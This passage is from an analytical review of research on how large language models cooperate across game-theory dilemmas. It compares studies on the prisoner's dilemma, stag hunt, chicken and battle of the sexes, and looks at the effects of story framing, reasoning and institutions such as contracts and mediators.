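The categories are also debatable. In a separate analysis of how much models' choices differ, Affonso groups the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma and the trust games as "prosocial", and hawk-dove (another name for chicken) with the auctions as competitive. Whether models "converge" on the stag hunt could therefore depend on which group it is put in.

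Chicken is the only one of the four games for which the study comes close to reporting a separate result. Twenty of the 25 models have a risk-taking score below 0.09. The study defines this score as the share of rounds in which a model takes the risky option in chicken, so these models yielded more than 91 per cent of the time. Fifteen of the 25 cooperated less than 40 per cent of the time in the cooperation games, and at least ten of those must be among the twenty that nearly always yielded in chicken.

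Many models that usually defect in one set of games nearly always take the action labelled cooperative in another, which is strong evidence against absolute consistency. It doesn't show that they are kinder in chicken. Affonso suggests that training discourages extreme outputs, but a heavy penalty for crashing could be enough to explain the result, as in Kundu and colleagues' game, though the supplement doesn't give the payoffs for chicken.

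The supplement's table of contents lists a table of cooperation rates "by model and game", but the table gives only one rate per model. The public dataset records which game was played in every trial, so it should be possible to calculate separate rates for the stag hunt, chicken and the battle of the sexes.

One analysis in the study does use features of play from individual games, such as how often a model changes its choice. The strongest common factor explains 24.8 per cent of the variation between models and the next explains 10.1 per cent. Affonso interprets these two factors as sociability and strategic skill. About two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained, some of which will be noise from models with few trials.

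### Different models met different partners

Affonso tested two groups of models differently. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with five trials planned for each combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed programs, with one trial per combination. The four Claude models at the top of the ranking were in the second group, and the two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were in the first.

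Comparing Opus with Haiku therefore mixes a difference between models with a difference between partners. The last column below shows how large the difference between partners is, based on the study's counts of how often each model's partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| | Partners | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | How often partners cooperated |
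|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Programs only | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| **GPT-5.4** | Programs only | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | Models and programs | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Models and programs | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | Models and programs | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | Models and programs | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

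Opus and Haiku both mostly cooperate only when their partner has, and Opus met much more cooperative partners. After the first round, Opus cooperated 68 per cent of the time and Haiku 37 per cent. If Haiku had met partners as cooperative as Opus's and responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates as before, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time. The difference in partners could therefore account for 14 of the 31 percentage points between the two models.

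This estimate is probably too high. Programs such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a cooperative player, so Opus's partners were more cooperative partly because Opus was. But the ranking in the middle of the table clearly depends on which partners each model met. For example, Gemini 3 Flash returned cooperation more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though Gemini's partners were slightly less cooperative.

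Scores at the extremes are much more reliable. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so more cooperative partners would hardly have changed its score.

Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso treats this as a distinct strategic personality. But Pal and colleagues found that the same model always cooperated in the first round of their prisoner's dilemma, so at least some of its behaviour here probably comes from the prompt or the mix of games.

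The mix of partners may also vary within each design. If every model in a group had met the same partners equally often, all would have the same number of cooperation trials, but the number ranges from 56 to 90 among the nine larger models and from 262 to 616 among the other sixteen. The larger models' rates are also less precise because their samples are smaller. Opus 4.6 has 72 trials, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 79 per cent.

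### All 144 games with ranked payoffs

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) avoid having to select games by using all 144 different two-player, two-option games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. TMGBench, a 2024 benchmark, covers the same 144 types but was designed to test strategic reasoning.

Ferraz and colleagues tested four open models in single-round games: Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The models chose the action that game theory recommends 71 to 89 per cent of the time, and did so most often when both players had an option that was better whatever the other did. The prisoner's dilemma is one such game, and the recommended action in it is to defect.

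The Qwen and Llama models largely chose like the one-step players described earlier, who pick the best reply to a partner choosing at random. In the stag hunt and chicken with payoffs from 1 to 4, both options average 2.5 against such a partner, so neither is a better reply. When the averages were equal, these models chose at about chance.

The rule works badly for coordination. In the eighteen games with two equilibria, pairs of Qwen or Llama models coordinated in only 17 to 33 per cent of cases, compared with 44 to 56 per cent for GPT-OSS and 47 to 53 per cent for people. Random play would reach an equilibrium half the time, because two of the four outcomes in these games are equilibria. Players who ignore their partner's incentives could easily do worse, as one-step players do in the battle of the sexes.

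Ferraz and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They could tell from these which option the payoffs favoured for the model, but not which option they favoured for its partner. That fits a rule that treats the partner's choice as random, although the activations may have contained that information in a form their method couldn't detect.

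The two versions of Qwen, one with and one without the extra training that turns a model into an assistant, made almost identical choices. But after the researchers accounted for the payoffs, the strength of the internal signal helped predict the choice only in the assistant version. Two models can therefore make similar choices across a whole battery of games but reach them differently.

### Scores for skill and comparisons with people

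Xie and colleagues' battery has 24 games, including one-shot versions of the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken and battle of the sexes. They tested 11 models and 50 people. Each model met every type of opponent in the same pool, which largely keeps differences in partners from distorting comparisons between models.

The models' scores for their actions range from 86 to 97 in the prisoner's dilemma, where people scored 91, and from 84 to 95 in the stag hunt, where people scored 88. The models rank fairly similarly in the two games, with a correlation of about 0.7, though Kimi K2 Thinking drops from sixth to tenth.

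Those numbers are not enough to tell whether models are equally cooperative in both games, because a score in this battery can combine payoffs, cooperation rates and other indicators on a scale from 0 to 100. A model could keep its rank because it generally plays well, even if it cooperates at different rates in the two games.

These batteries mostly cover models from 2024 to early 2026, and none of the three includes a model released since mid-2026. Affonso's study appeared in April 2026, and its newest models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, among others. Ferraz and colleagues published in September 2026 but used older models.

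*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare models with people, and concludes that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people are. Many of these studies tested even older models, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

That conclusion is too broad to be very informative, because it would fit a model that cooperates more than people in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma as well as one that cooperates less. The clearest figure in the table is for GPT-3.5, which cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people. Eleven of Affonso's 25 models cooperated less than 37 per cent of the time, though in repeated games and a wider mix of dilemmas.

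Teo's table also gives little evidence about differences between games. Only one of its 15 studies lists the stag hunt and chicken, and that study is one of two with no human participants. The coordination group combines the battle of the sexes, where models did worse than people, with number-guessing games, where they played closer to equilibrium.

Za, Panos and Cuhel come closer to testing for a stable decision rule. They collected more than 200,000 decisions from seven frontier models and used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios to predict its behaviour in others. The predictions explained 51 per cent of the variation in the new scenarios on average and 70 per cent in the best case, which is much better than predicting the same rate everywhere. This accuracy would be evidence of consistency across games if the new scenarios included kinds of game not in the first set.

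## The same games told as realistic scenarios

Most of the experiments so far gave the models rules and a number of points for each outcome. People who ask a model for advice usually describe a situation in words, so cooperation rates from these games are of limited use if they change when the same incentives are presented as a story. Cobben and colleagues built GT-HarmBench to study how models behave in such stories. Its latest version has 1,535 scenarios, down from 2,009 in the first.

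### How a risk becomes a game

The scenarios are based on risks catalogued in the MIT AI Risk Repository. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classified 604 of its 1,612 entries as involving several parties whose choices affect one another, then identified which of six games could describe each risk. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken, battle of the sexes, pure coordination (where the players only need to choose the same option) and "no conflict" (a version of the harmony game). The average risk fitted three of the six, which suggests that real situations seldom correspond to just one payoff matrix.

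GPT-5.1 wrote 1,816 scenarios, one for each pairing of risk and game. Each has two first-person accounts of about 300 words, one per player, and a payoff matrix, which the models being tested don't normally see. GPT-5.1 then graded the scenarios out of 10 for realism and for how clearly they matched the intended game, and Cobben and colleagues kept those that scored at least 8 on both. About 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios passed, but only 65 per cent of the stag hunt scenarios did.

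One model therefore wrote the stories and graded them, and it was also one of the models tested. In a small human check, two members of the research team sorted 30 scenarios into the six games without seeing the payoffs, and they agreed with each other on 26. Their agreement doesn't show that they identified the intended game, since both could have mistaken the same stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. Five of the models named the intended game more than 90 per cent of the time, which is somewhat more reassuring.

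In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The story covers all four outcomes.

| The minister | The rival | Result for the minister | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerates** | Limits | A decisive edge in the air and prestige; the best outcome | T |
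| **Limits** | Limits | Rough parity and less risk of accidental escalation | R |
| **Accelerates** | Accelerates | A dangerous arms race, worse than if both had limited | P |
| **Limits** | Accelerates | Outmatched and blamed for it; the worst outcome | S |

Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. The story makes clear how the payoffs rank but not how far apart they are, and the weight a player must give the rival's interests to cooperate depends on those gaps. Two models that give the rival's interests the same weight could therefore choose differently because they assume different payoffs.

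Unlike games with points, the scenarios also involve people who aren't players. In another scenario, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial can each explain the risks properly or rush patients into signing. Each does better if both explain the risks than if both rush, so explaining counts as cooperation. But a model may recommend it only because it protects the patients, not because it benefits the other psychiatrist.

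### Two averages of 47 per cent

The experiment covered fifteen models, the newest from December 2025. Each model received the two accounts in separate queries and chose an action for each side. Each model thus played against itself, but the prompts contained nothing about the opponent, so they gave no particular indication that it was the same model. The main measure is utilitarian accuracy, the share of plays that reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. The last column gives the utilitarian accuracy of two players who choose by tossing fair coins.

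| Game | Scenarios | Average of 15 models | Coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 490 | 47% | 25% |
| **Chicken** | 379 | 77% | about 43% |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 141 | 47% | 50% |
| **Stag hunt** | 317 | 57% | 25% |
| **Pure coordination** | 180 | 80% | 50% |
| **No conflict** | 28 | 100% | 25% |

In the battle of the sexes, both matching outcomes have the highest total payoff, so two of the four outcomes count as successes. The models averaged 47 per cent, about what they would have got by choosing at random, and most scored between 40 and 60 per cent.

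In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation counts towards the score. The average is 47 per cent, but hardly any model is near it. Scores range from 2 to 98 per cent, with six models below 30 and five at 75 or above, so the average mostly reflects how many low-scoring and high-scoring models the researchers happened to include.

Pairing different models instead of copies of the same model lowered the average by 13 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and raised it by 6 in the battle of the sexes. Cobben and colleagues calculated these results by combining choices the models had already made. In the prisoner's dilemma, if half of the models always cooperate and half never do, copies reach mutual cooperation in half of their games, but randomly matched pairs do so in only a quarter. Mixing models helps in the battle of the sexes because two copies often each insist on their own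 favourite outcome.

Tossing a coin scores higher in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma because outcomes where only one side yields tie with mutual yielding in a third of the scenarios and beat it in 6 per cent. This doesn't explain the high average for chicken, which is also 77 per cent when outcomes are scored by the worse-off player's payoff, a measure that favours only mutual yielding.

Utilitarian accuracy counts pairs of choices, so it is lower than the cooperation rates in earlier sections. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides defected in 32 per cent of plays and only one cooperated in about 21 per cent, so roughly 58 per cent of individual choices were cooperative. The same calculation gives about 69 per cent for the stag hunt and 83 per cent for chicken. These figures differ, so at least one model did not cooperate at the same rate in all three games.

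A model can also score highly without understanding the games well. Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B identified the game correctly 11 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, yet it reached the best joint outcome more often than GPT-5.2, which identified the game correctly 96 per cent of the time.

### The first option on the list

Part of the 80 per cent in pure coordination comes from the order of the options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the usual explanation to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. In one of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between two equally good standards, Alpha and Beta. It chose Alpha because that name comes first in both the alphabet and the story, and because it could expect the other player to reason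 the same way.

Choosing the first option makes sense if both players see the same order. When the researchers shuffled the order separately for each player, in scenarios that also stated the payoffs, coordination fell by 10.5 percentage points from about 85 per cent. If models simply take the first option in some scenarios, shuffling would break half of those matches, so the fall suggests that models choose by order in about a fifth of scenarios. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, while GPT-4o lost 18 and ended up close to chance.

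The order of the options can also affect choices in games where it offers no such help. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) found that models favoured options because of their position in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B showed a strong bias when they answered directly and a weaker one when they reasoned first, while GPT-4o showed a strong bias in both cases. Such a bias can be mistaken for cooperation, which may have happened when Llama 2 and GPT-3 played the prisoner's dilemma in the study by Akata and colleagues.

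### Taking the story away

Cobben and colleagues also ran the scenarios as bare payoff matrices, with the options called A and B. The table shows average utilitarian accuracy for the 14 models that played both versions, calculated from each model's results.

| Game | As a story | As bare numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 50% | 3% |
| **Chicken** | 77% | 79% |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 46% | 23% |
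| **Stag hunt** | 59% | 48% |
| **Pure coordination** | 79% | 97% |
| **No conflict** | 99% | 93% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the models reached the equilibrium of mutual defection 91 per cent of the time when they were given only numbers and no story. Twelve of the 14 practically never reached mutual cooperation, including the one that had done so in 98 per cent of the stories. Nearly all the models therefore looked selfish when tested only on numbers, although they differed greatly from one another in the stories.

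The other games don't fit well with the idea that stories make models kinder. The average for chicken barely changed. Pure coordination improved without the story, probably because A is an obvious choice when the only alternative is B, whereas a story may contain several reasons to prefer either option. The battle of the sexes got much worse, falling well below what coin-tossing would achieve, as one would expect if each copy chose the option with the larger payoff for itself.

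The averages also hide an odd result from Llama 3.2 3B. Without the story, it rose to 94 per cent in the battle of the sexes and 100 per cent in pure coordination, but fell to 0 in the no-conflict game. The most likely explanation is that it chose the same letter every time, which would always match a copy of itself but would fail whenever that letter belonged to the worse option.

Adding numbers while keeping the story lowered utilitarian accuracy by 10.6 points across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and raised equilibrium play by 7.7 points. The drop in accuracy was about half as large as when the story was removed altogether. With the numbers added, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, hardly changed for four models, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

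Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. They used another model to label 12,255 records of reasoning from four models. Arguments based on the player's own payoff appeared 27 percentage points more often when the pair missed the best outcome, and concerns about AI safety appeared 10 percentage points more often when the pair reached it. These are only associations, and a model's written reasoning may not have produced its choice.

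The collapse in the prisoner's dilemma has another possible explanation. A model that gives weight to the welfare of patients or civilians has a reason to cooperate in the stories that is absent when the story is removed. It could follow the same rule in both versions and still go from nearly always cooperating to never cooperating. Separating the effect of wording from the effect of these outsiders would require keeping the points fixed and changing only the social setting.

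### Friends and chief executives

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, had already run a similar test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They presented the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, stag hunt and harmony game in five settings each: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, talks on environmental commitments, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends seeking a compromise. All four games used the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2 in different arrangements, and each model made 300 one-shot choices for every combination of game and setting.

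Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates for two of the settings off the published charts, so these figures are approximate. Each cell gives the rate for the chief executives first, then the rate for the friends.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
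| **Chicken** | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| **Stag hunt** | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| **Harmony game** | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

When the scenario involved chief executives, GPT-4 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken and always cooperated in the harmony game. It mostly chose the option that could earn 10 points, the rule "optimists" followed in the Barcelona experiment. When the scenario involved friends, it cooperated almost every time in all four games. Its measured absolute consistency therefore depended on the scenario, ranging from hardly any among executives to nearly perfect among friends.

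Lorè and Heydari concluded that the game matters more than the setting for GPT-4 and, to a lesser extent, for Llama 2, while the setting matters more for GPT-3.5. They measured how much each game and each setting improved a statistical prediction of each model's choices. For GPT-4, a game contributed about 0.16 on average and a setting about 0.05.

That comparison depends heavily on which settings the researchers chose. The friends' chat alone contributed 0.16 for GPT-4, as much as a typical game, while the other four settings contributed between 0.01 and 0.03 each. The result could have been different if the five settings had been three kinds of friendship and two business meetings. A better summary is that the setting controls how much the payoffs affect the models' choices. In GT-HarmBench, too, the difference between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken is 27 points with the story and 76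 without it.

The payoffs also make GPT-4's loyalty to friends harder to interpret. In this prisoner's dilemma, the pair gets 10 points in total if both cooperate and 12 if only one does. A player who values both players' points equally should defect if it is sure that its friend will cooperate. GPT-4 nearly always cooperated, which looks more like following a norm about friendship than maximizing the pair's total. The friends would meet only once, which a selfish player would treat as a reason to defect. When the researchers asked GPT-4 why it cooperated, the reason it gave was that a single meeting would leave no later chance to repair the damage from defecting.

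GPT-4 also mentioned a shared aim of maintaining the friendship, whereas in the business setting it mentioned maximising profit. The settings may therefore have changed what GPT-4 treated as its goal, although Lorè and Heydari say they told it to maximise its gains.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give GPT-3.5 the highest robustness score because its behavior changed least between the two settings, but they acknowledge that this isn't a sign of skill. GPT-3.5 defected more than half the time even in the harmony game, where defecting can only lose points, and in one explanation it treated 2 points as more than 3.

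### Later evidence on wording

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) tested only the prisoner's dilemma, but with a much wider range of stories. They varied the topic, whether the players were allies, enemies or neutral, and whether the story was set in the real world or an imaginary one. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 stories for each combination. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama then played each story twice, with the meanings of A and B swapped the second time.

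GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 per cent of the time and with enemies 44 per cent. Its overall rate was 59 per cent in both real and imaginary worlds, but the two differed greatly in some scenarios. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, for example, it cooperated 98 per cent of the time in the real world and 37 per cent in an imaginary one. The models' choices varied just as much when they explicitly recognised a prisoner's dilemma.

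Some of that variation may come from the stories. In the example that Robinson and Burden print, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible conditions for loans. The story describes mutual cooperation as a moderate success and lone defection as a short-term advantage, but never makes clear which is better for the defector. A model might also favor strict or flexible conditions regardless of the payoffs. Unclear ranking is less of a problem in GT-HarmBench, whose example stories rank the outcomes much more explicitly.

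Newer studies also suggest that wording matters, though they don't repeat the full comparison of games and settings. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) cites work by Engel and colleagues in which the framing of a prisoner's dilemma strongly affected models, with effects similar in kind to those in human experiments. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) cast models as a chief executive in repeated games and found no qualitative change in how well they inferred the opponent's strategy. A story may therefore change how a model plays without changing how well it infers its opponent's strategy.

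The language of the prompt also affects results in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In a shared-fund game, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* found that every model cooperated more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points. By contrast, the smaller models tested by Huynh and colleagues defected least in Vietnamese. In the battle of the sexes, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that joint rewards varied substantially with language and model.

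### From advice to action

GT-HarmBench's scenarios have realistic subjects but simple interactions. The players meet once, choose at the same time and have equal power. The minister can't inspect the rival's factories or respond to a broken promise next year, although real arms control depends on both. A model that chooses to accelerate in the story might cooperate if it could monitor the rival, and a model that chooses to limit might stop doing so after being deceived.

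Cobben and colleagues also describe the models as advisers who recommend an action for someone else. An agent that acts for itself or for a client may have tools, instructions and a record of earlier dealings, any of which could affect its choices more than the story does. Another model checked 2,666 samples of the models' reasoning and found signs that they suspected a test in only 9, though it could detect only suspicions they wrote down. None of the experiments in this section involved deployed agents, so they don't show whether an agent that cooperates in a written dilemma would also cooperate when deployed, in the same type of game or any other.

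## Interventions: does a change in one game carry over to the others?

Comparing a model's choices across games shows how they vary, but not what causes them. A more direct test is to change one thing, such as how long the model reasons or what it knows about its partner, and see in which games its choices change. If a single disposition drives the model's behaviour in every game, anything that shifts that disposition should change its behaviour in all of them.

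However, the shifts should not always go in the same direction. The table shows what theory predicts when an intervention raises a player's goodwill (the weight α on the partner's payoff), confidence in its partner, or aversion to risk.

| What the intervention raises | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goodwill** | more cooperation | more stag | more yielding |
| **A selfish player's confidence that the partner will cooperate** | no change | more stag | less yielding |
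| **Risk aversion** | no change | less stag | more yielding |

An intervention that makes a selfish model more trusting should therefore raise cooperation in the stag hunt and lower it in chicken. These opposite changes would be evidence that the model follows one rule, even though they would look inconsistent in a list of cooperation rates. The battle of the sexes has no column because neither of its actions counts as cooperating. Knowing what the partner will do helps in that game, which is why asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move changed its play.

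### Reasoning before choosing

Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. They began with a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Each of four players either keeps some points or puts them into a shared fund. The experimenter then doubles the fund and divides it equally among the players. A player who puts in one point gets half a point back, and the other three get half a point each. A selfish player therefore keeps everything, while a player who values another player's point at more than a third of their own (α above 1/3) contributes.

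GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round trials. When it worked through the decision in 15 steps before answering, it contributed in only a third of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half.

The steps may have caused some of this drop. GPT-4o wrote them, and in Li and Shirado's example, the last of the five steps is to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model given that step would probably contribute less however long it reasoned.

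Their second experiment avoids this problem by comparing ordinary models with versions built to reason before answering. It adds a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the model divides an amount between itself and someone who has no say. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

| | Share given away | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: contributed |
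|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o → o1** | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking** | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| **DeepSeek V3 → R1** | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking** | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

All twelve comparisons show a drop, although two or three of the drops are small. The dictator game is especially informative because the recipient can't do anything, so lower expectations of the partner can't explain why a model gives less. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce something like goodwill.

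But a single quantity of goodwill doesn't explain the sizes of these effects. With extended thinking, Claude gave away less money than o1, yet it cooperated in 96 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and o1 in 16 per cent. DeepSeek V3 gave away almost half its money and then defected nearly every time. In the dictator game, a player who puts weight α on the other player's payoff should keep everything if α is below 1 and give everything away if α is above 1. GPT-4o instead split the money equally in 99 per cent of trials, which looks more like a norm of fairness.

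Punishment did not consistently change in the same direction as cooperation either. Li and Shirado also ran three games in which a player can pay to penalise someone who behaved unfairly. The reasoning versions of the OpenAI and Google models punished less in all three. For example, in the game where the victim is a third party, o1 punished the unfair player in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4o. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less when they were the victim, but more in the third-party game and in a bargaining game where a player can reject a low offer. The increase in third-party punishment suggests that reasoning does not simply make models unwilling to pay for anyone else's benefit.

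In all three cooperation games, cooperating requires a sacrifice. The experiment does not include the stag hunt or chicken, where even a purely selfish player may have good reason to cooperate, so it can't show whether reasoning lowers cooperation in general or only when cooperating requires a sacrifice.

### Newer models and reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, cited by Tewolde and colleagues, also found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues' own results suggest that the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models has since disappeared. In their one-shot dilemmas, Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning on or off, and a small Qwen model that isn't a reasoning model defected too. They speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

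The lower cooperation in CoopEval could also be due to its prompts, which tell each model to maximise its own points. Pal and colleagues had found that a sentence to that effect was enough to stop Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o from cooperating in the first round of a repeated game. GPT-4o cooperated in nearly every trial for Li and Shirado. In CoopEval, where it also reasoned before choosing, it cooperated only about half the time in most of the dilemmas and about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game.

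Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt, where cooperation needs no sacrifice, as a check. It gives a little evidence on the effect of reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4.0 points with reasoning and 4.3 without; two players who both hunt stag get 5 each. Each pairing was run only three times, so the difference could easily be chance.

Reasoning also doesn't prevent cooperation when a model has something other than points to reason about. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning in GT-HarmBench, which presents the games as stories, and reached mutual cooperation in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. These results may mean that reasoning makes models more thorough in pursuing whatever goal they think they have. In a bare game with points, that goal is usually a high score.

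### Training on one game

Developers can also train a model to cooperate in one game and then test it in others. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral principles. They report that some of the learned strategies carried over to several other two-player, two-option games.

Such a result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because very different rules lead to the same action in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer rewards a model for the two players' combined points. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating always raises the total, so the model learns to cooperate every time. It might have learned to maximise the total or to pick whichever action sounds cooperative.

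Those two rules lead to different actions in other games. If the partner is sure to hunt hare, a model that maximises the total also hunts hare, while a model that always picks the cooperative-sounding action hunts stag alone. In the version of chicken where going straight alone pays 6, the first model goes straight if it is sure the other driver will yield, and the second model yields. In the battle of the sexes, neither rule determines which event the model chooses. A high cooperation rate in the new games would therefore be evidence for the cruder rule. A better test would use games in which the rules lead to different actions and check which rule the model follows.

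Tewolde and colleagues argue that relying on training works only if developers and users want a cooperative model, and that in one-shot dilemmas such a model loses points to less cooperative ones. They therefore studied rule changes that could lead even selfish players to cooperate.

### Why promises cause crashes in chicken

Cobben and colleagues tried five such changes on six models by adding text to the GT-HarmBench scenarios:

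- **Messages.** The players exchange non-binding messages before choosing.
- **Contracts.** They sign a binding agreement about what each will do.
- **Penalties.** They sign an agreement that fines anyone who breaks it.
- **Payments.** They transfer money depending on what each of them does.
- **A mediator.** A trusted third party privately recommends an action to each player.

All five interventions raised utilitarian accuracy, which averaged 62 per cent without them. The gains ranged from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator.

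In chicken, however, two of the changes made collisions more common. Both sides went straight in 6 per cent of cases before the changes, 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often went straight after reading in the added text that the other side would swerve.

Theory predicts this for players with little goodwill. A selfish driver goes straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to yield, and a promise to yield makes it think so more readily. If both drivers receive such a promise and believe it, they both go straight and crash. In a stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag would help, because a selfish player who expects its partner to hunt stag wants to do the same.

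The crashes also help explain why models yield so often in chicken to begin with. A player that put enough weight on the other player's payoff would yield even when the other was certain to yield, but many of the models evidently stopped yielding once a crash seemed unlikely. They probably yielded earlier more to avoid a crash than to benefit the other player.

Contracts caused more crashes than messages. The contract to yield existed only as text in the prompt, so the model could still go straight while relying on the other side's promise to yield.

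Contracts did damage in chicken that the small improvement in the overall average doesn't show. Chicken makes up about a quarter of the scenarios. If every additional crash under contracts replaced a best joint outcome, chicken alone lowered the overall average by about 8 points, and the other games must have gained about 14 points on average to produce the net improvement.

A mediator can avoid the problem by coordinating its recommendations, which gives the players a convention that goodwill and promises cannot. It can tell one driver to yield and the other to go straight, or tell both to yield. It can also tell a couple which event to attend.

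### Four dilemmas and four institutions

Tewolde and colleagues tested a similar set of institutions in CoopEval, but built them into the game, so that contracts actually changed the players' points. Six models played four dilemmas in every possible combination of partners. Two of the dilemmas are a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a three-player public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense. They do best together if both name 5, but selfish sellers undercut each other down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

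The four institutions were:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's past partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

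The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on them. The percentages in the table are calculated from the average payoffs in each game, where 0 per cent is what the players get if everyone defects and 100 per cent is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column gives points in the stag hunt, where the maximum is 5.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Stag hunt (points) |
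|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No institution** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 3.7 |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 4.8 |
| **Reputation** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 5.0 |
| **Reputation, fuller version** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 4.9 |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 4.7 |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 4.3 |

Contracts worked best on average in the four dilemmas but worst of all the institutions in the stag hunt, while reputation did the reverse. An institution that works well in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore work poorly in a stag hunt, even with the same models.

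Tewolde and colleagues prove that each institution can support full cooperation among selfish players if the game is likely enough to continue and players see enough of the past. They were surprised that the results differed so much. The results may differ partly because the institutions require different amounts of trust.

Repetition can turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until its partner first defects and then always defects. With an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, two conditional cooperators expect 10 points each in total, and two defectors expect 5 each. When the two types meet, the defector expects 7 and the cooperator 4. A selfish player should therefore cooperate if it thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is above 1/4, whereas in a single round it would do better to defect whatever its partner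 did.

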